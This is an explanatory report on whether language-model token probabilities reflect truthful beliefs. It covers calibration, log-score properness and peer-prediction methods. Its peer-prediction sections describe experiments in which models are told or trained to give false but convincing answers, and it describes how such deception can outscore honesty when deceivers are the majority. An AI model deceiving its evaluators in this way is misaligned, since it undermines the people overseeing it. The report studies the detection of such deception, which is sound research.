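# Can a language model's token probabilities be read as truthful reports of what it believes?

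## What is assumed when token probabilities are read as beliefs?

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants use such models to write replies by repeatedly picking a continuation and adding it to the text. Because much of what people write makes claims about the world, researchers also read these probabilities as beliefs. If a model gives a high probability to "Paris is the capital of France", they assume the model considers the claim likely to be true. They use the probability to grade other models' answers or to decide when to trust an answer.

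Inferring "the model believes this" from "this text is probable" requires two assumptions. The first is that the model reports its degrees of belief truthfully. The second is that the probability of a text can stand in for the probability of what the text means. Either can be false even if the other is true, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

### From tokens to strings

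Models read and write in tokens. A token may be a short word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one and together are called the next-token distribution. Programmers usually see them as logarithms, called "logprobs". Some companies keep their models' logprobs private, but one can approximate them by sampling many answers and counting. Wagner and Abend note this in *Express Your Doubts* (2026), a position paper against reading logprobs as probabilities of events.

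The chain rule of probability turns next-token probabilities into a probability for a whole text. For a prompt $x$ and a string $s$ made of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it gives

$$p(s \mid x) = p(t_1 \mid x)\cdot p(t_2 \mid x, t_1)\cdots p(t_n \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{n-1}).$$

This product is the string probability, the probability that the model gives to one exact sequence of tokens. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as just a distribution over strings, and includes a toy example whose alphabet has only the letter "a". A string of $n$ copies of "a" has probability $2^{-(n+1)}$, as it would if the model gave probability 1/2 to another "a" and 1/2 to stopping at every step. The empty string gets 1/2, "a" gets 1/4, "aa" gets 1/8, and the probabilities of all the strings sum to one.

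A language model also assigns a probability to stopping, and longer strings tend to have lower probabilities however credible their content. An answer of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a string probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, but this doesn't mean the model is almost certain that the answer is false.

A word's probability also depends on how the prompt is phrased. Wagner and Abend compare the bare opening "Paris is the capital of" with the same request written as a question with a space for the answer. "France" is a natural continuation of both, but the model computes a separate distribution for each, so "France" has no single probability.

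### One coin, four probabilities

Suppose someone tosses a bent coin and covers it. A user describes the coin to a model and asks how it landed. Four quantities could be called "the probability of heads".

| Quantity | What it is the probability of | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Event probability | The coin landing heads, whatever any model computes | 0.60 |
| Latent belief | The coin having landed heads, as the model is supposed to hold it | 0.70 |
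| Semantic probability | The model answering "heads" in any wording | 0.80 |
| String probability | The model answering with the exact word "Heads" and then stopping | 0.45 |

The last value comes from the chain rule. If "Heads" is a single token with probability 0.50, and the model then gives 0.90 to stopping, the product is 0.45. The semantic probability also includes the other wordings, "Heads!" (0.05), "heads" in lower case (0.10) and "The coin landed on heads" (0.20), for a total of 0.80. Answers that mean tails have a total probability of 0.18, and refusals to guess have the remaining 0.02.

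Unlike the others, the latent belief can't be read off the model's output. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers it from many responses to the same case. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, disclaims any access to a model's "true belief" and works only with quantities that an outsider can measure. Whether latent beliefs exist is disputed, but the assumption of truthful reporting makes no sense without one, so the coin example assumes that the model has one.

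The four numbers differ for three reasons. The gap between 0.45 and 0.80 comes from wording, since the model can answer heads without using the exact word "Heads". The gap between 0.80 and 0.70 is the difference between how often the model tends to answer heads and how likely it holds heads to be. The gap between 0.70 and 0.60 is the model's error about the coin. A researcher who sees only 0.45 would conclude that the model leans slightly towards tails, although every other number in the table favours heads. The gaps can also cancel. If the model had put three quarters of its heads answers into the exact word "Heads", the string probability would have been 0.60, matching the coin by luck.

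Gupta and colleagues (2025), cited by Wagner and Abend, found that language models generally favoured heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair. That result alone does not show whether the models expected heads or merely tended to write the word "heads".

### The two assumptions

Truthful reporting means that the reported probability equals the latent belief. If $b(m)$ is the latent belief in a claim $m$, and $r(m)$ is the probability that the model reports for it, the assumption is

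$$r(m) = b(m).$$

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the same distinction in different terms, between a model's subjective belief, which drives its choices, and its elicited belief, which an experimenter gets by asking. In that paper, the report is a stated probability, which the model writes in its answer, such as "70%". In methods that use token probabilities, the report is a number computed from the next-token distribution.

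*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) formally defines honesty for peer prediction, a method that scores an answer by how much it helps a model predict someone else's answer. The predicting model is honest if the probability it first reports for the other answer equals its prior, and the probability it reports after seeing the answer being scored equals the conditional probability implied by that prior. This definition does not depend on the correct answer to the question or on the model's motive. In the coin example, the model's answers amount to a report of 0.80 when its belief is 0.70, so the report is not truthful, although nothing in the example involves an intention to deceive.

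The semantic proxy is the use of a string or token probability in place of a belief about meanings. It assumes that the probability of one wording can replace the probability of the meaning. With $S(m)$ for the set of all strings that express $m$, the assumption for a chosen string $s$ in that set is

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_{s' \in S(m)} p(s' \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the semantic probability. Computing it requires a rule for deciding which strings share a meaning, which is a problem in itself. The equation holds exactly only when no other wording of the same meaning gets any probability. Many uses need only a weaker condition, such as that the more likely meaning also has the more likely string.

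Even that weaker requirement can fail in a model whose reports are truthful. For example, a model might believe that heads is 70% likely and give answers that mean heads 70% of the time, with probabilities of 0.28 for "Heads", 0.22 for "heads" and 0.20 for "The coin landed on heads". Its only answer for tails is "Tails", at 0.30. Grouped by meaning, these answers match the model's belief. But anyone who compares exact strings will find "Tails" more probable than "Heads" and wrongly conclude that the model thinks tails is more likely.

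For the reverse case, suppose a model is told to answer with the single letter A for heads or B for tails, and always complies. Each meaning has only one possible token, so token probability and semantic probability coincide. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, single out true/false and multiple-choice questions because one token holds the entire response. Now suppose the model believes heads is 70% likely but, having been trained to give its best guess, assigns A a probability of 0.98. The semantic proxy still holds, but truthful reporting fails, since the token probability overstates the model's belief by 28 percentage points. Adding up the probabilities of synonyms, which would fix the first case, doesn't help here because each answer has only one wording.

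Dixon gives a clinical example of how much a model's wording can change when its meaning does not. "Urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same assessment of a patient. One prompt might give them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a rewording with the same information might give them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for the urgent meaning stays at 0.60. These numbers are invented, and the total might not stay constant in practice. Dixon also distinguishes the total from the probability that the evidence supports, which is 0.51 in the example.

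*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) points out that a model outputs one distribution over the whole vocabulary, whereas a question such as "is this word acceptable here?" needs a separate yes-or-no probability for each word. If ten words fit a gap equally well, each can have a token probability of at most 0.1, even though all ten are acceptable. The paper therefore converts the raw probabilities based on how spread out the local distribution is. For the word "airplane", the conversion gives 0.58 in a negative context, where the word is plausible, and 0.001 in an affirmative one, where it is not. The converted probability still concerns whether a word fits, not whether a claim is true.

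Methods in use often need both assumptions. Qiu and colleagues define honesty for a reported probability, but to obtain the number their software forces the predicting model to produce the other participant's exact answer and records the log-probability of that text. Typical answers ran to several hundred words, so the number measures the probability of only one of very many possible phrasings. The score compares the text's log-probability with and without the first participant's answer as context. Some of the effect of phrasing may cancel in that comparison, but how much is an empirical question that the definition of honest reporting doesn't settle.

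An earlier peer-prediction paper, *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), assumes that an idealised model's predictions accurately estimate how one careful review of an item relates to another, without referring to what the model believes. The paper calls this assumption "strong". Because it requires accuracy, the gap between 0.70 and 0.60 in the coin example would have to be closed, as well as the gaps before it.

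### Why calibration does not settle the matter

The usual evidence that a model's probabilities mean something is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives probability $p$, about a share $p$ turn out true:

$$\Pr(m \text{ is true} \mid r(m) = p) = p.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate calibration with an image classifier, which should be right on 80% of the pictures for which it is 80% confident. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so it can't be checked on a single forecast. Its formula compares reports directly with outcomes and has no term for the latent belief.

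A calibrated forecaster can conceal almost everything it knows. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention a weather forecaster who is trivially calibrated because they give the annual average chance of rain every day. Suppose that, over 100 days, radar shows a 90% chance of rain on 20 days and a 15% chance on the other 80, so it rains on about 18 plus 12, or 30, of them. A forecaster who sees the radar but announces 30% every day is calibrated, even though none of the announcements matches what the forecaster believes.

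Some measures of calibration even favour this behaviour. Expected calibration error, a common one, groups forecasts by the probability given and averages the distance between that probability and the observed frequency. Suppose that over 100 days the chance of rain differs slightly from day to day but is always near one half. If a forecaster announces each day's exact chance, each group contains one day, which was either wet or dry, so the error in each group is about 0.5. If the forecaster announces 0.5 every day, all 100 days fall in one group, and the error is typically about 0.04.

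Researchers soften the effect by pooling neighbouring probabilities, but *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that the uninformative forecast gets a lower error than the truthful one at any sample size, under all calibration measures known at the time, including smoother ones. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) had proposed that a measure should give forecasters who know the true distribution a reason to report it. The usual forms of calibration error don't meet this requirement, but strictly proper scoring rules do, because forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their actual probability.

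A forecaster can be truthful without being calibrated. Suppose a forecaster believes that a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time and says so, but the coin lands heads on only 60% of tosses. The forecasts are truthful, though they are ten points too high. If someone then trains the forecaster to say 60% while its belief stays at 70%, the forecasts become calibrated but are no longer truthful.

According to Wagner and Abend, the probability of an answer will match the probability of an unobserved event if the model's belief is correct and the model gives each answer in proportion to that belief. We would expect good calibration if both conditions held, but also if an error in the belief and an error in how the model reports it offset each other. We cannot tell these cases apart from calibration data alone.

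### Base models and post-trained models

How plausible the assumptions are depends on how developers trained the model. A base model has only been pretrained, which means developers adjusted it to give a higher probability to each next token in a very large body of existing text. Its target is the distribution of what people write, so even a perfect base model would inherit people's habits about what to mention, and grouping synonyms would not remove that bias. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 finding by Paik and colleagues that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

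A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further to give good answers, usually in two steps. First they train it on examples of instructions with helpful responses. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward function scores single answers, not the distribution as a whole, so the model's average reward would be highest if it put all its probability on the best-scoring answer. In practice, developers prevent this by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained distribution.

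The same probability can therefore have different origins. In a base model, 0.80 for answers meaning "heads" estimates how often such a text would continue that way. In a post-trained model, it may partly reflect which answer training rewarded. Nakkiran and colleagues tested both kinds of model, from four families and with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Base models that answered directly in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated over meanings. Instruction training with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration.

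## Why do some methods treat token probabilities as truthful reports?

The main argument for truthful reporting is that a model learns to report what it believes because pretraining uses a score that rewards forecasters for doing so. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Statisticians score forecasters with the same quantity, with the sign reversed, and call it the log score. A forecaster who gave probability $r(o)$ to the outcome $o$ that occurred receives $\log r(o)$. The log score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe.

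### Why the log score rewards honest forecasts

Suppose a forecaster believes that outcome $o$ has probability $b(o)$ but reports $r(o)$, and that all these probabilities are above zero. Judged by the forecaster's own beliefs, the expected score is $\sum_o b(o)\log r(o)$. An honest report would have an expected score of $\sum_o b(o)\log b(o)$. The shortfall from reporting $r$ is the difference,

$$\sum_o b(o)\log\frac{b(o)}{r(o)} = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,r).$$

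This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It can't be negative, because $\log x \le x-1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only at $x=1$. Putting $x = r(o)/b(o)$ gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,r)=\sum_o b(o)\log\frac{r(o)}{b(o)}\;\le\;\sum_o b(o)\left(\frac{r(o)}{b(o)}-1\right)=\sum_o r(o)-\sum_o b(o)=0.$$

The two sides are equal only when $r(o)=b(o)$ for every outcome, so any other report has a lower expected score than the honest one.

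Suppose a forecaster believes a bent coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. The table gives the score for four possible reports, using natural logarithms.

| Reported chance of heads | Score if heads | Score if tails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.70 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 0.90 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

Hedging lowers the forecaster's average score by 0.08, and exaggerating to 90% lowers it by 0.15. Many natural-looking scoring rules don't favor honesty in this way. If the score were the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest report of 0.70 would score 0.58 on average and a report of 1.00 would score 0.70, so the forecaster would do better by claiming false certainty.

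### What log loss guarantees about a trained model

In pretraining, the frequencies in the text take the place of the forecaster's belief. For a given opening, let $q(o)$ be the share of training texts that continue with $o$, and let $p(o)$ be the model's probability. The model's average log loss on that opening is

$$-\sum_o q(o)\log p(o) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $H(q)$, the entropy of the text, does not depend on the model. The loss is lowest when $p=q$. The optimum of pretraining therefore matches the distribution of the training text, and the proof establishes nothing more than that.

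The result extends from tokens to strings, since the log-probability of a string is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It also extends to meanings. The probability of a meaning is the total probability of the strings that express it, so a model that gave every string its correct frequency would express each meaning as often as writers do. Real models only approach this optimum, although Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated over meanings in question answering.

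The formula for log loss has no term for belief or truth. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about it mention heads 80% of the time. The model that minimizes log loss on their writing gives heads a probability of 0.80. A model that gave the true chance, 0.60, would have a log loss about 0.09 higher.

A more careful version of the argument concerns information that a network contains but its output does not reflect. If that information would improve the network's forecast of the next token, using it would lower the loss, so training pushes the network to use it. After enough training, the probability the network outputs should closely match what it has computed about the next token. This is a good reason to expect truthful reports about text, but it doesn't extend to reports about the coin. A network could represent a 60% chance of heads internally and still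 output 0.80, and more pretraining would not close the gap, because 0.80 is the better forecast of what people write.

Training also pushes the model only weakly towards truthful reports where text is scarce. If a prompt occurs once in a million training examples, and the model assigns a probability of 0.90 where 0.70 would be right, the error adds only 0.00000015 to the average loss. Questions at the edge of human knowledge are similarly rare, yet trustworthy probabilities would be most useful for them. Post-training replaces the log loss on ordinary text with other goals, so the argument from log loss applies only to the first stage of a chat assistant's training.

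### Peer prediction

The log-loss argument best suits methods that need predictions of text rather than of the world, and peer prediction is the main example. Economists designed it for surveys and reviews in which nobody can check the answers. An honest and informed answer should help predict what other informed people will say, so the method pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's. The original version, from 2005, required the organiser to know the joint distribution of everyone's answers. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* proposes that a language model can supply this distribution, on the grounds that such models roughly estimate the distribution of all human language, which is what the log-loss argument concludes when applied to text.

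Qiu and colleagues use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models when no reliable judge is available. Several participant models answer the same question. A separate, usually much smaller model, called the expert, predicts the answers but doesn't grade them. In each round, one answer is the source and one is the target. The expert computes the probability of the target answer twice, with and without the source answer in its prompt.

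With $n$ participants and $m$ experts, the procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, runs through every combination of source $s$, target $t$ and expert $j$, which makes $n^2m$ rounds. Each round adds

$$\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)$$

to the source's score, where $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the two answers. The source gains if its answer made the target's answer easier to predict, and it loses if its answer misled the expert. The target earns nothing in that round, but participants don't know which role they have, so they have no reason to answer carelessly. The expert has its own score, to which each round adds

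$$\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t \mid A_s) + \log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t).$$

These are two log scores, one for each prediction, so the proof above applies to both of them.

In the paper's worked example, three participants answer a legal question about when the best evidence rule does not apply. One of them, Eve, gives a nonsensical answer about a mind-reading specialist. In one round, conditioning on her answer lowers the log-probability of the target's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so her score is the difference, −16.4.

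| Answer to predict | Eve as source | Ruth as source | Grace as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve's | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| Ruth's | −16.4 | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| Grace's | −5.0 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| Source's total | −16.7 | 34.9 | 33.8 |

Algorithm 1 also pairs each answer with itself, and most of Grace's total comes from that pairing. The proofs leave these pairs out. Without them the ranking is the same, but Ruth's lead over Grace grows from 1.1 to 9.5.

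### What the theorems prove

Theorem 1 adapts a result by Schoenebeck and Yu. It assumes that each participant has a private answer and that all participants and experts share one prior, a joint probability distribution over everyone's answers. If they are all paid their scores, everyone being honest is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium pays anyone more on average.

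Qiu and colleagues prove that the expert will be honest by citing Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper on scoring rules for the strict properness of the log score. For a participant, they compare an honest answer with any altered version of it. The expected loss from altering the answer is again a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. The average honest score equals the mutual information between the source's and the target's answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Altering an answer can't increase mutual information, so no other equilibrium can give a higher average score.

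But another equilibrium can give equally high rewards. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no", and the experts accounted for the swap, mutual information would stay the same. In practice, experts that have learned ordinary English would interpret "yes" as yes, which gives honest answers an advantage that isn't part of the theorem.

The theorem defines answers as strings, and the paper gives texts of up to 1,024 characters as one possible answer set. Under that definition, even paraphrasing one's private answer counts as deception. The expert also predicts strings, so its honesty doesn't depend on a semantic proxy. A proxy is involved only when someone interprets the resulting score as a measure of how much the source revealed about the question.

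Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic and drop it in Theorem 2, where each agent draws its own prior from a common population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with nobody able to gain more than $\epsilon$ on average by deviating. This holds with probability $1-\delta$ if the numbers of experts and participants satisfy

$$\min(m,n) \ge 16K\log\big(K + |\mathcal{A}|/\delta\big).$$

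Here $K$ stands for $(I_0+L_0)/\epsilon$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. $I_0$ limits how strongly any prior can link two participants' answers, and $L_0$ limits how far two priors can disagree about one answer. The theorem also requires a slightly changed algorithm that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

The formula requires more participants and experts as the set of possible answers grows. With $K = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a question with four options requires about 720 participants and as many experts. If the answer can be any ASCII text of up to 1,024 characters, it requires about 795,000 of each. The paper's experiments use at most 16 participants and 6 experts. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with far fewer, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments. The paper's defence of the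 bounds $I_0$ and $L_0$ also fits short answers better, because its examples are multiple-choice questions in which everyone gives each option at least a 1% chance. For a long answer, the probabilities two models give to the exact wording can easily differ by a factor of thousands.

### Must the expert be honest?

The paper appears to contradict itself about whether the experts must be honest. In the caption to its diagram of the method, they "are assumed to be honest", but the introduction lists among the method's merits that they need not be. Slides from a talk by Qiu and colleagues show how both can be true. In the slides, a "trustworthy interpreter" called Carol turns Alice's answer into a prediction of Bob's. Because Carol might be a powerful AI with no commitment to honesty, the slides propose rewarding her for accurate predictions. The method therefore always needs honest reports from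 Carol, but the reward can give her a reason to report honestly even if she is not honest by disposition.

The experiments never applied that reward. Qiu and colleagues say they did not need to train the experts on their scores, because small models worked well as experts and other evidence suggests that weaker models "tend not to be deceptive", though they cite no study for the claim about deception. The theorem therefore supports the honesty of an expert trained on its log scores, but the experimental results depend on the assumption that an expert without that training is already honest. The claim that weaker models tend not to be deceptive is plausible for a model with 135 million parameters, which probably cannot plan a deception. But an inability to deceive does not guarantee $r=b$. A weak model may have no stable belief about what Bob will write, or instruction training may have shifted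 its probabilities away from its best prediction. The experts in the training experiments had been through instruction training.

An incentive also works only if the agent responds to it. A related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, asks each voter to predict how the others will vote and uses the predictions to reward honest votes. Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, applied several versions of it to 871 code review items that four language models had judged. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. Liu notes that the method's original assumptions fit models poorly, since models are not strategic agents and largely share their pretraining data. The result gives reason to doubt that an incentive will help with models that nobody has trained on it, though it doesn't refute Theorem 1, which concerns a different method and agents that try to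 raise their scores.

### How well peer prediction works

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. They rewrote multiple-choice questions to require free-form answers and used the correct answers only to check the results.

The main training experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Training on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy from 50.8% to 43.1% after 2,000 steps, and to 34.2% after 7,000. The next stage was meant to restore accuracy by training the model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert model that produced the scores had just 135 million parameters. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.7% in the mildly damaged model and from 34.2% to 43.2% in the badly damaged one. The paper describes this as recovering most of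 the loss, and the recovered share was between 50% and 60%. The same training did worse when a language model graded the answers directly, even one with 7 billion parameters.

A 135-million-parameter model could hardly have solved many of these questions, so its predictions must have contained some useful information that it could not have provided as a judge. The researchers found the same pattern when they used the scores to tell honest participants from deceptive ones, all copies of one model, with some told to give false but convincing answers. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

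The paper explains this with a juror who hears an informant's testimony before predicting what a defendant will say. A juror who could solve the case alone gains little from the informant, but one who couldn't relies on the testimony. An honest informant then helps a lot and a liar does a lot of damage, so the difference between their scores grows. In a further test, the method identified a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

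The correlation between average scores and accuracy varied by subject. It was 0.66 across science and technology subjects, 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where better answers tended to score worse. Scores also depended on who else was answering. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest models, but when two or more participants were deceptive, the deceptive answers scored higher. With a smaller expert, a participant did better on average by staying honest than by switching to deception, even in a mostly deceptive group.

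An honest expert could produce the reversal seen in the deceptive groups. If most participants write falsehoods, a false answer helps predict the others' answers, so a truthful expert would reward it. The accuracy gains and the failures measure whether the final scores track correct answers, which is the method's purpose, but they don't show whether the expert's reported probabilities match its beliefs.

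### When wording cancels

The score in Algorithm 1 compares two probabilities of the same text, so the effect of wording might cancel out. The following derivation, which is original to this report, shows when it does.

Suppose the target's answer expresses a single meaning $m$ in the wording $w$. Its string probability is the probability of the meaning times the probability of that wording given the meaning:

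$$P(A_t) = P(m)\,P(w \mid m).$$

The same holds once the expert has seen the source's answer, so the source's score splits into two terms:

$$\log\frac{P(A_t \mid A_s)}{P(A_t)} \;=\; \underbrace{\log\frac{P(m \mid A_s)}{P(m)}}_{\text{meaning}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log\frac{P(w \mid m, A_s)}{P(w \mid m)}}_{\text{wording}}.$$

If the source's answer does not change the probability the expert assigns to the target's wording given its meaning, the wording term is zero and the score depends only on the meaning. Suppose the expert initially assigns the target's meaning a probability of 0.2, and this exact wording a probability of 0.1 given that meaning. The string probability is then 0.02. If the source's answer raises the probability of the meaning to 0.5 and leaves the wording probability at 0.1, the string probability becomes 0.05. The score is $\log(0.05/0.02) = \log(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.92,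 because the wording probability cancels.

Now suppose the source reveals nothing about the answer but writes like the target, and the expert picks up on the style. The probability of the right meaning stays at 0.2, but the probability of the exact wording given that meaning rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The string probability therefore rises from 0.02 to 0.06, and the source scores $\log 3$, or 1.10. This is higher than the score of the source that raised the probability of the right meaning from 0.2 to 0.5. The semantic proxy fails here even though the expert may have been truthful in both cases, and making the expert more honest would not fix it.

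Averaging over many answers doesn't remove the effect. If the expert's probabilities are correct, the average score is the mutual information between the two answers, and the chain rule for mutual information splits it into

$$I(A_t; A_s) = I(M_t; A_s) + I(W_t; A_s \mid M_t),$$

where $M_t$ and $W_t$ are the target's meaning and wording. Neither part can be negative. On average, then, shared style adds to a source's score, and the addition is zero only if the source's answer says nothing further about the target's wording once the meaning is known. A ranking needs a weaker condition. If every source gets the same bonus for style, the bonus doesn't change their order.

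The problem grows with the length of the answer. If the expert initially gave a target a probability of 0.2, the meaning term can't exceed $\log 5$, or 1.61, however informative the source is. The wording term grows with the number of tokens. If a similar style made each token of a 300-token answer 1% more likely, the source would gain about 2.99. In the legal example, Ruth's answer raised the log-probability of Grace's by 14.8, which in natural logarithms is a factor of about 2.7 million. Helping the expert predict which of four options Grace chose couldn't account for that unless the expert had initially given her option almost no probability. The rest of the gain must come from the reasoning that the two answers share, their phrasing, or both. Qiu and colleagues confirm that the reasoning makes up most of the tokens and so dominates the scores. They see this as a strength, since the method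 then evaluates the argument as well as the final answer.

Their prompts partly control for style. Each prompt includes answers to three earlier questions from the target, Bob, whether or not it also includes the answer from the source, Alice. These examples can show that Bob writes in long sentences or numbers his steps, so Alice's answer adds less information about his style. But they can't show how he will phrase this particular answer. If Alice calls an unknown length $h$ and solves for it in a certain order, the expert may assign a higher probability to Bob doing the same, whether or not her result is right. In the deception tests, the participants were copies of one model, and the honest copies also shared a prompt, so their answers may well have been similar in wording as well as content.

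Part of the score reflects phrasing, which may not matter much for training. If correct answers to a question tend to be phrased alike, rewarding similar phrasing still improves accuracy, as it may have done in the experiments. The effect of phrasing matters more when someone reads the score as a measure of how much the expert's belief about the answer changed.

### Scoring raw and rewritten text

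*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* addresses the same problem in reviews of scientific papers and restaurants. Its token-based method uses a language model to work out how probable one review is given another. Scoring the reviews as written could reward "shortcuts", such as two reviewers having a similar style or repeating the same terms from the paper. A language model therefore first rephrases and summarises each review to make the style uniform and remove superficial content, and the method scores the rewritten versions.

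Rewriting reduces the number of ways to express each meaning. If every meaning had exactly one permitted wording, $P(w \mid m)$ would equal 1 for that wording and the wording term in the derivation above would disappear. Real summaries only approach this. The rewriting model may also remove, as superficial, a detail that a good reviewer noticed and a poor one missed.

Even with uniform wording, a reviewer who has read only the abstract can be rewarded for mentioning a submission's topic, because a careful reviewer will mention it too. The paper therefore has two versions of its mechanism. The basic version rewards a review for helping the model predict another review. The synopsis version first gives the model a synopsis, such as the abstract, and rewards a review only for improving the prediction further. Suppose a review raises the chance that another reviewer will mention symmetric functions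 from 0.1 to 0.6. In the basic version, this adds $\log 6$ to the review's reward. The synopsis version adds nothing if the abstract alone would have raised the chance to 0.6.

The experiments used reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference, and from the restaurant site Yelp. Three ways of removing information from a review all lowered its expected score significantly in both datasets. On the ICLR data, reviews written by people scored highest, followed by those from GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5, and the synopsis version widened the gap between the human reviews and both models' reviews. Rewriting the reviews in a similar style before scoring makes it less likely that human reviews help to predict other human reviews just because people write alike. The ranking doesn't test whether the scoring model reports its beliefs.

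### Log-probability as utility

In all these methods, a higher probability means that the model expects something more strongly. The same training objective can also support a reading in which the model wants it more. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, set out a theory of how a network might consist of several smaller agents with their own goals. They represent each agent $i$ by a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes and need a utility function that measures how much it values each one. Since developers train language models to maximise the expected log-probability of text, they take the log-probability itself as the utility:

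$$W_i(o) = \log P_i(o).$$

They draw on active inference, a theory of the mind in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it predicts. In their example, an agent that likes cats is a distribution that assigns high probability to seeing itself pet a cat. A language model acts by choosing the next token, so its distribution over what happens next is also its distribution over what it does.

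In the proof, the forecaster could change the report but not the coin, and did best by matching the coin. With a 70% belief in heads, reporting 0.90 instead of 0.70 lowered the expected log score from −0.611 to −0.765. Lee and colleagues instead hold the agent's distribution fixed and vary the chances of the outcomes. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.70 has an expected utility of −0.611 if heads comes up 70% of the time, −0.441 if it comes up 90% of the time, and −0.357 if heads is certain. This agent does best if the coin always lands on the side to which it gives the higher probability.

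Whether the numbers are beliefs or preferences also matters when two agents are combined. Suppose one gives heads 0.70, the other gives it 0.60, and they settle on about 0.65 by averaging on a logarithmic scale. If the numbers are beliefs, this is a reasonable way to pool two opinions. If they are preferences, the first agent has lost, because it now gets heads less often than it would have alone. Lee and colleagues prove that when two agents with different distributions combine this way over two possible outcomes, one can gain only if the other loses. With three or more outcomes, all the agents can gain.

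On this reading, a probability of 0.80 for an answer meaning "heads" reflects both how much the model favours giving that answer and how strongly it expects heads. The probability can therefore differ from the model's belief even when it is calculated correctly. The objection that a model's answers are choices about what to say rests on the same idea.

The training objective may not give the model a preference, however. Training adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of text that already exists. It doesn't follow that the finished model acts to make high-probability outcomes happen, just as a weather forecaster paid by log score can't make it rain. Lee and colleagues take the link between probability and preference from active inference and present it as part of their modelling setup. They first define each agent with a belief distribution and a separate welfare function, and only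 later set welfare equal to $\log P_i$. Under the general definition, an agent can expect rain and dislike it, but once welfare equals log-probability, an agent that thinks rain more likely than sunshine must also prefer it.

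## How are probabilities of strings turned into probabilities of meanings?

The probabilities of all possible strings sum to one, so different wordings of the same answer take probability from one another. Holtzman and colleagues named this effect surface-form competition in 2021. Wagner and Abend illustrate it with a coin toss, where a model may give some probability to "heads" and some to "the coin landed on heads". The competition can leave the less probable meaning with the most probable string, as in this invented case:

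| Answer | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | Heads | 0.30 |
| "The coin landed on heads" | Heads | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | Tails | 0.35 |
| Other text | Neither | 0.10 |

"Tails" is the most probable string, so software that always picks the most probable string would print it. But adding the probabilities of strings with the same meaning gives 0.55 for heads and 0.35 for tails, so heads is the more probable meaning.

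These totals leave out the other text. Researchers often renormalise them, here by dividing both by 0.90 so that they sum to one, which gives 0.611 for heads and 0.389 for tails. These are the probabilities of each side given that the model names a side, and they don't show how often it does. A model that gave heads 0.055 and tails 0.035, and declined to guess the other 91% of the time, would have the same renormalised values. Renormalising also hides answers that nobody recognised. If "It came up tails" accounts for 0.04 of the 0.10 probability left for other text, the correct renormalised value for heads is 0.585, not 0.611.

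### Listing or sampling the strings

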